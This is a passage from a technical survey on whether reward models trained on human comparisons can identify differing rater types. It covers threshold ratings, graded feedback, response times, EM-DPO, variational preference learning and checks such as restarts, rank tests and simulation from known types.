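The features aren't identifiable, even if the rewards are. If f and g are two features with weights u and v, then the features f + g and f − g with weights (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2 give the same rewards. Many sets of criteria therefore fit the choices equally well, although Barreto and colleagues suggest interpreting each learned feature as a criterion that people use.

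They also derive a bound on the gap between a model's average error on the training data and its error in the population. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound is lowest when each label comes from a different rater. The bound concerns how well the data measure a given model's error, not whether they determine the raters' tastes, so it doesn't contradict the case for repeated labels. With one label per rater, identifiers add no information because no two labels come from the same person. A sensible compromise is to collect enough labels from each person to estimate their tastes, and collect the rest from more people.

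### Ratings against fixed thresholds

Fixed thresholds, such as "acceptable" and "excellent," supply the zero and the unit that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses two of them to recover the mean r and spread s of a response's normally distributed reward. Let z₁ and z₂ be the normal scores of the shares of judgments that put the response above the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂. Then

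s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. The formulas give very different spreads for two responses with nearly the same mean:

| | Judged acceptable | Judged excellent | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 90% | 30% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Response b | 65% | 45% | 0.75 | 1.96 |

The model predicts that b would win 51% of direct comparisons. These comparisons would suggest that the two are about equally good, but they would not show that opinion on b is much more divided.

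Two thresholds give two equations for two unknowns, so a third is needed to test whether the rewards are normally distributed. If half the raters give a response a reward of 2 and the other half give it −1, the same 50% of judgments clear both thresholds. The formula for s then divides by zero, although the true spread is 1.5.

All raters must also use the same thresholds. If strict raters set both thresholds higher and lenient raters set both lower, the estimated spread combines differences in strictness with differences in reward. When the variation in strictness is normal with spread t and independent of the rewards, the estimate is √(s² + t²) instead of s. Strictness cancels when one person compares two responses, which is a good reason to collect comparisons as well.

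The researchers obtained their threshold labels from existing reward models or language-model judges, not from people, and set the thresholds at chosen percentiles of the models' scores. This costs less than human labeling, but the zero and unit of the learned reward then reflect how those models score quality. Human ratings of even a small sample of responses would help check whether people judge quality the same way.

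### How much better, on a scale

Many interfaces ask how much better one response is than another. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, note that Meta collected four levels of preference for Llama 3, from "marginally" to "significantly" better. In training, Meta treated the top two levels as the same and discarded the rest.

They propose converting the levels to numbers between 0 and 1 and training on those. Their key assumption is that the average label equals the win rate on any scale. Suppose the win rate is 0.8. Binary labels then have a variance of 0.16. On a scale with a tie in the middle, 60% of labels might be 1 and 40% might be 0.5, which gives the same average but a variance of 0.06. The analyst therefore needs less than half as many labels for the same precision.

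But under this assumption, graded labels don't make the reward more identifiable. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected training loss is the same for every scale, so unlimited graded data lead to the same reward as unlimited two-way choices. They suggest making the assumption hold by telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. Raters who follow this instruction report a guess about other people's choices rather than the strength of their own preference.

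Asking raters how strongly they prefer one option could identify much more. In the population with the even vote, if every rater reported their reward difference accurately, three quarters would report 0.62 in favor of a and one quarter 2.94 in favor of b. One rating from each person would then determine the average of −0.27, without repeated labels or known rater types.

The result depends on everyone using the scale the same way. If the minority avoids extreme ratings and reports 1.47 instead of 2.94, the average becomes 0.46 − 0.37 = +0.10, and a appears better. Like choices, ratings therefore don't show whether one person's units match another's. They are more useful for comparing the strength of one person's preferences across different pairs, as long as that person uses the scale consistently.

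### What response times reveal

People tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows how response times can replace assumptions about the noise in a rater's choices.

Without such assumptions, even one rater's majority choice can be misleading. Suppose a rater perceives a as better by 1 in 60% of judgments and b as better by 3 in the other 40%. The rater usually chooses a, but the average perceived difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, in favor of b. The standard models exclude this case by assuming symmetric noise.

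Response times help if larger perceived differences always lead to faster choices. The choices made within any given time limit are then the ones with a perceived difference above some size. If a is chosen at least as often as b within every time limit, then differences above any given size favor a at least as often as b, so the average difference can't favor b. The analyst doesn't have to know the noise distribution or exactly how time relates to strength of preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that data from the standard models of random utility, and from a standard model in psychology where evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, always pass this test.

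In the example, the choices of b are faster, so b leads at short time limits and a leads when all the judgments are counted. The test is therefore inconclusive. It can confirm the majority choice or cast doubt on it, but it can't show that the other response is better, because a response that loses overall can't lead at every time limit. To establish that b is better, the analyst would need to know how time relates to strength of preference. If a judgment took, say, 6 seconds divided by the perceived difference, choices of a would take 6 seconds and choices of b would take 2, and the analyst could recover the average difference of −0.6.

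Under the stronger assumption that the noise is symmetric, response times can reveal a preference between two responses that the rater has never compared. Suppose half of all judgments between a and c end in a choice of a within 3 seconds, while it takes 5 seconds for half of all judgments between b and c to end in a choice of b. The rater's typical preference for a over c is then stronger than for b over c, so the rater prefers a to b. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, response times can predict the win rate of a over b.

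The argument for one rater's judgments also applies to single judgments by many raters, provided that response time depends on strength of preference in the same way for all of them. If most raters mildly prefer a and a minority strongly prefer b, the data would then contain many slow choices of a and a smaller number of quick choices of b. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2022), in *Who Likes It More?*, study the use of response times to learn about group preferences in surveys.

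Response times are easy to record, but the assumption that faster choices reflect stronger preferences is doubtful for chatbot answers. Raters spend most of the time reading, and they read at different speeds. If the raters who prefer b are fast readers or careless workers, their preferences will look stronger than they are. Measuring each rater's usual speed on other pairs would remove part of this problem, but a rater who cares more about every pair would then look the same as one who reads faster.

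### The least data for each target

For each target, the table lists the smallest addition to ordinary comparisons that identifies it and the assumptions required. When a method needs several labels from each rater, those labels are assumed to be independent.

| Target | Least data | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward differences for one rater type | Win rates on pairs that connect all the responses | Known link and temperature |
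| Lasting disagreement on a pair | Two labels on the pair from each rater | Indifferent raters choose at random |
| Share of judgments with no strict preference | A "no preference" option | Raters use it only when they have no preference |
| K types' choice probabilities and shares on one pair | 2K − 1 labels from each rater | Known number of types |
| Two types' rewards and shares on one set of responses | Pooled win rates for five responses, or full rankings of four | Logistic noise; with win rates, the population isn't one of the rare exceptions |
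| Whether the same people hold two preferences | One label on each of the two pairs from every rater | Preferences stay the same between the two labels |
| Order of average rewards, types unknown | A number of labels per rater that grows with log(1/Δ) | Bounded rewards and one known temperature for all |
| Average reward difference, types known | One label from each type on every pair | Logistic noise with the same temperature for all |
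| Average reward difference from one answer per rater | A rating of how much better one response is | Everyone uses the scale in the same way |
| A new rater's reward | That rater's own labels, on pairs that vary every relevant feature | The learned features cover the rater's tastes |
| Mean and spread of a response's reward | Shares of judgments above two thresholds | Normal distribution and shared thresholds |
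| One rater's order of two responses, noise distribution unknown | Response times that pass the test at every time limit | Stronger preferences always lead to faster choices |

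## Estimating rater types and checking the result

A program that fits three rater types always returns three, even if the data can't determine them. Some methods sort raters into a few types and fit a reward to each. Others give every rater a position in a continuous space and compute a reward from that position. Both can predict choices well and still describe the raters wrongly, so an analyst has to check more than the fit.

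### Expectation-maximization on a small mixture

Expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between estimating which type each rater belongs to and refitting the types. In the earlier population with an even vote, three quarters of raters choose a over b with probability 0.65 and one quarter with probability 0.05. Suppose each rater labels the pair three times, and the analyst starts by guessing two equally common types, which choose a with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2.

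1. Responsibilities. A rater who chose a, a and b had a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 of doing so under type 1 and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 under type 2. The types have equal weights, so the probability that this rater belongs to type 1 is 0.147 / (0.147 + 0.032) = 0.82. This is called type 1's responsibility for the rater. It is 0.98 for raters who chose a three times, 0.33 for those who chose it once and 0.05 for those who never did.
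2. Weights. Type 1's new share is its average responsibility over all raters, which is 0.559.
3. Rewards. The analyst refits each type to all the labels, counting each rater's labels in proportion to the type's responsibility for that rater. The probabilities of choosing a become 0.730 and 0.209, so the reward differences are 1.00 and −1.33.

The analyst repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. The likelihood, the probability of the data under the fitted model, never falls between rounds. A second round raises type 1's share only to 0.568, but with enough raters the estimates slowly approach the true values.

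If each rater gives only one label, the data determine only the win rate, and EM's other estimates depend on the starting guess. From the same starting guess as before, EM estimates that type 1 makes up 52.5% of raters and that the two types have choice probabilities of 0.740 and 0.234. Starting from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 instead gives a share of 41.8% and probabilities of 0.829 and 0.264. EM stops after one round in both cases because both solutions reproduce the even vote exactly, so another round can't improve them. The average reward difference is −0.01 in the first solution and +0.06 in the second, while the true value is −0.27.

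### A language model for each type

EM-DPO, by Chidambaram and colleagues, applies EM to direct preference optimization. Each rater type has its own copy of a language model. For each rater and each copy, the method multiplies the probabilities that the copy gives to the rater's choices, then converts these products into responsibilities as above. Each copy then trains on every label, weighted by the copy's responsibility for the rater who gave it.

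Besides the test with opposite personalities, the researchers simulated 1,500 users from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each user answered 32 questions, so EM-DPO had far more than one label per rater. On new users, the best-matching copy for each country predicted 73.5% of choices correctly on average. A single policy reached 73.0%, and policies trained with the true countries reached 74.0%. Knowing the true countries raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so accuracy on this test is weak evidence of whether EM-DPO found them.

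EM-DPO also produced larger reward margins between chosen and rejected answers, even compared with the policies trained on true countries. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it may have found structure within the countries. But margins also tend to grow with longer training, and EM-DPO trained for five rounds.

The method takes the number of types and a starting point as inputs. The researchers chose the number by testing on users from known groups, and the margins favored four types on both datasets, although the personality data had only three. They started from a clustering of the raters' answers and warn that EM is sensitive to the starting point.

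### Inferring a rater's position from several labels

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, avoid fixed types. One neural network, the encoder, converts several labels from the same rater into a probability distribution over a position z, a list of numbers that represents the rater's tastes. Another network computes the reward of a response from its text and z. Training maximizes

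average log-probability of the rater's choices given z − c × KL(distribution of z, standard normal distribution),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and c is a chosen weight. The penalty keeps z close to uninformative unless it improves the predictions. Poddar and colleagues also found that the unit of reward varied widely between positions, as one would expect from comparisons. They dealt with this by replacing a reward with its average predicted win rate, which always lies between 0 and 1.

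The main language tests used data from UltraFeedback, whose responses have separate scores for helpfulness, honesty and other criteria. Each simulated rater judged by one criterion, and the encoder received two to eight of that rater's labels. The tests excluded pairs on which all the raters agreed.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeated the tests with newer language models and found that the method often ignored z. This is called posterior collapse. They counted how many of the numbers in z varied noticeably between raters:

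| Test and language model | Accuracy of a single reward | Accuracy with z | Share of z that varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two criteria, GPT-2 (Poddar and colleagues) | 49.8% | 74.8% | not reported |
| Four criteria, GPT-2 (Poddar and colleagues) | 53.5% | 61.5% | not reported |
| Two criteria, Llama 3.2 3B (Kim and Kim) | 62.3% | 62.4% | 88% |
| Four criteria, Llama 3.2 3B (Kim and Kim) | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0% |

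With four criteria, the model had become an ordinary single-reward model. The problem is harder to spot with two criteria, because z varied between raters but hardly improved the predictions.

Kim and Kim suggest reversing all of a rater's labels and checking whether the rater's estimated position, z, changes. If z stays the same, it contains no information about what the rater wants. They also trained the model to produce opposite positions from opposite labels, and accuracy on the four criteria rose to 61.6%. That increase is better evidence for their method than the reversal test, since training now forces the model to pass that test. *VISTA* (2026) describes a similar check, which compares the model's results using a user's own position with its results using another user's. If the results are equally good, the model hasn't personalized anything.

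Barreto and colleagues describe each rater by individual weights on features that all raters share. They followed Poddar and colleagues' four-criteria test as closely as they could and got 61.6% accuracy, compared with the published 61.5%. The two methods represent raters quite differently, so their nearly equal accuracy gives no reason to believe either description.

Both tests measured predictions of new choices by raters whose labels were in the training data. To test whether the features also work for new raters, Barreto and colleagues used public reward models as raters, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on another dataset. They left out one rater at a time, learned the features from the others, and fitted the missing rater's weights to 50 labels. In most cases, the fitted model predicted the missing rater's choices at least as well as a single reward did. They had removed pairs on which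 two or fewer raters disagreed with the majority, so the test covers only contested pairs. Reward models also average over many people, and real individuals may differ more.

### Why good predictions don't show that the types are right

Observationally equivalent models predict new data equally well. In the earlier example of taste for length, a model in which 40% of raters are indifferent and one in which those same raters are evenly split between tastes of 3 and −3 get the same score on any anonymous comparisons held back for testing. An analyst can therefore reject a model that predicts poorly, but can't tell from good predictions whether its rater types are right.

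In the UltraFeedback test by Li and colleagues, the mixture models fitted to pairs, including EM-DPO, sorted rankings by criterion hardly better than chance. They still predicted preferences about as well as a single reward function, which was right 58.2% of the time.

*Position*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measures how much overall error can understate the error within groups. It simulates two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes and fits a single Bradley–Terry reward to their pooled choices, which gives weights close to zero. The mean squared error is 0.008 for the pooled win rates but between 0.06 and 0.07 within the groups, so a typical error is about 9 percentage points for the population and 25 for a group. In a second simulation, the ratio of within-group error to overall error rises from 1.08 to 4.32 as the spread between the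 groups' preferences grows from 0 to 3.

These demonstrations show the problems with fitting one reward to two groups, but they don't test whether a two-type model could recover the groups. The paper argues that pooled comparisons can't identify conflicting groups at any sample size. This is true of groups of equal size with exactly opposite preferences, but most other pairs of Bradley–Terry types are identifiable in principle when there are enough options.

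Overall scores can also hide differences in real data. *MixDPO* (2026) finds that common kinds of comparison dominate the overall score on PRISM, so it also reports averages over groups defined by age, education and other characteristics.

### Simulating from known types

An easy first check on a fitted mixture is to run the fitting method on data simulated from known types. The analyst chooses the types and their shares, then simulates choices on the same pairs as in the real data, with the same number of labels per rater. If the method can't recover those types, there is little reason to trust its results on real data.

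Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) estimated mixtures of preference orderings on a large scale in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven language models to choose repeatedly between pairs of items, such as jokes or possible victims of a runaway car, then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry orderings and some coin-flip choices to the anonymous win counts. Each mixture describes a single language model instead of a human population, but the estimation problem is the same.

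Across 720 simulated fits, the researchers varied the number of orderings, how similar the orderings were, and how often choices were coin flips. The correlation between true and estimated scores was 1.00 in an example with one ordering and 0.95 in an example with five, where most of the error was in the least common orderings. Recovery failed when the orderings were both numerous and highly correlated. It also failed when coin flips dominated, even with a single ordering. The researchers call recovery faithful for up to four orderings, but the simulations they describe have one, two, three or five.

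The mixture fitted to the real choices of one language model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, in the car dilemmas had an effective number of 4.89 orderings, with a 95% interval from 4.86 to 4.91. That is close to the maximum of five and in the range where recovery was less accurate. The narrow interval measures uncertainty only assuming the mixture model is correct.

The simulated choices came from the same kind of model that the researchers fitted, so the test can't detect wrong assumptions. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors could look like several orderings, and that they haven't independently validated the orderings they found. Some of the orderings clearly didn't represent values. When DeepSeek-R1 compared the populations of American cities, two fitted orderings ranked Denver third and the most common one ranked it 41st, although it is the 19th largest.

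They also fitted the mixture to human votes on the car dilemmas. One ordering, which protects children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of comparisons, and another, which protects people of high status, for 26%. The model draws an ordering separately for every comparison, so the same person could contribute to both, and the percentages are not necessarily shares of people.

### Restarts and the rank test

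The analyst should also run the fit from many starting points and compare the solutions with the highest likelihoods, after matching the types' labels. If solutions with nearly equal likelihoods have different rewards or shares, the data haven't determined those quantities. In the EM example with one label per rater, two starting points were enough to reveal this. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the data have determined them, because a prior or a common starting procedure can lead every run to the same answer. Chawla and colleagues ran four chains of random samples for each fit and marked the fits whose chains didn't converge. Convergence shows that the chains sampled the same distribution, but that distribution depends on the prior as well as the data.

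Another test measures how much each win rate changes when each unknown changes slightly. These rates of change form a matrix, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which the win rates can move. If the rank is smaller than the number of unknowns, some combination of small changes to the unknowns has no effect on the win rates, at least to a first approximation.

In the earlier example, 70% of raters have a taste for length of 2 and 30% have a taste of −1. The model has three unknowns, the share and the two tastes. If every pair differs by a hundred words, there is only one win rate, so the rank is 1. Adding pairs that differ by 50, 200 and 400 words raises it to 3. But if half the raters have a taste of 2 and half have a taste of −2, the rank is never above 2, however many length differences the analyst includes, because changing the tastes to 2.1 and −2.1 keeps every win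 rate at 50%.

If the matrix has full rank, no other solution close to the fitted one produces the same win rates. A distant solution still might, so the analyst should also refit the model from different starting points. The analyst should also check whether the matrix is close to losing rank, because then some combination of parameter changes barely affects the win rates, and estimating it will take very many labels.

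### New pairs and known raters

If a model is correct, fitting it to a different mix of pairs should give the same answer, apart from sampling error. Suppose an analyst fits a single taste for length to a population in which 70% of raters favor length and 30% are against it. The estimated taste is 1.02 from pairs that differ by 50 words, and 0.22 from pairs that differ by 400 words. Such a large change shows that the model needs more than one type of rater.

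A stable estimate doesn't prove that the types are identifiable, because two equivalent models remain equivalent on any mix of pairs. For the same reason, accurate predictions on pairs left out of the fit don't prove it either. Chawla and colleagues tested such predictions and found that the mixture matched or beat a single ordering in most cases. This supports using more than one ordering but doesn't show that the fitted orderings are correct.

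Recording which rater gave each label can separate models that anonymous comparisons can't. In the example of taste for length, each rater could judge the same pair twice, independently, with a length difference of a hundred words. Raters would repeat their first answer 67% of the time if 40% of them are indifferent, and 84% of the time if that 40% are split between opposite tastes. A hundred raters would usually be enough to tell which model is right. If raters can't judge the same pair twice, the analyst can test whether the fitted types correctly predict which choices on different pairs come from the same person.

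### Reporting a range and choosing within it

When a check fails, the analyst can report all the values that fit the data instead of a single estimate. The range depends on what the analyst assumes about the strength of preferences. For a win rate of 0.60 under logistic noise, the average reward difference between a and b has these limits:

| Strongest possible preference for a | Strongest possible preference for b | Range of the average difference | Largest loss from choosing a | Largest loss from choosing b |
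|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.36 to 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.26 to 1.86 | 0.26 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 10 | −1.83 to 0.62 | 1.83 | 0.62 |

With a limit of 2 on both sides, response a has the higher average reward in every population that fits. With a limit of 5, either response could have the higher average, but choosing b risks a much larger loss. If instead nobody could prefer a by more than 2 but some raters might prefer b by 10, as in the college-admissions example, b is the safer choice. The win rate is the same in all three rows, so the report should state the limits and give the reasons for them.

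For a larger mixture, the analyst can search for the highest and lowest values of the quantity of interest among solutions whose likelihood is practically as high as the best. Listing only the solutions found by restarts may miss the extremes and make the range look too narrow. *Position* recommends that papers on diverse preferences also report each subgroup's composition and results, the size of the identification gap, and how much the conclusions depend on the assumed mixture.

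Chidambaram and colleagues combine the policies from EM-DPO into one by minimizing the maximum regret, which means choosing the response with the smallest worst-case loss. In the opinion-poll test, the largest regret of any group was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single policy trained on everyone and 3.54 for an equal mixture of the separate policies. Adding a constant to a type's reward doesn't affect its regret, but changing the reward's unit does.

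Their method protects against not knowing which type a user belongs to, but it assumes that EM has found the right types. If restarts produce several equally likely sets of types, the developer should calculate regret over all of them. A developer who doesn't trust any fitted types can use Nash learning. Gölz and colleagues give a worst-case guarantee for it that covers every population with bounded rewards and a common temperature.
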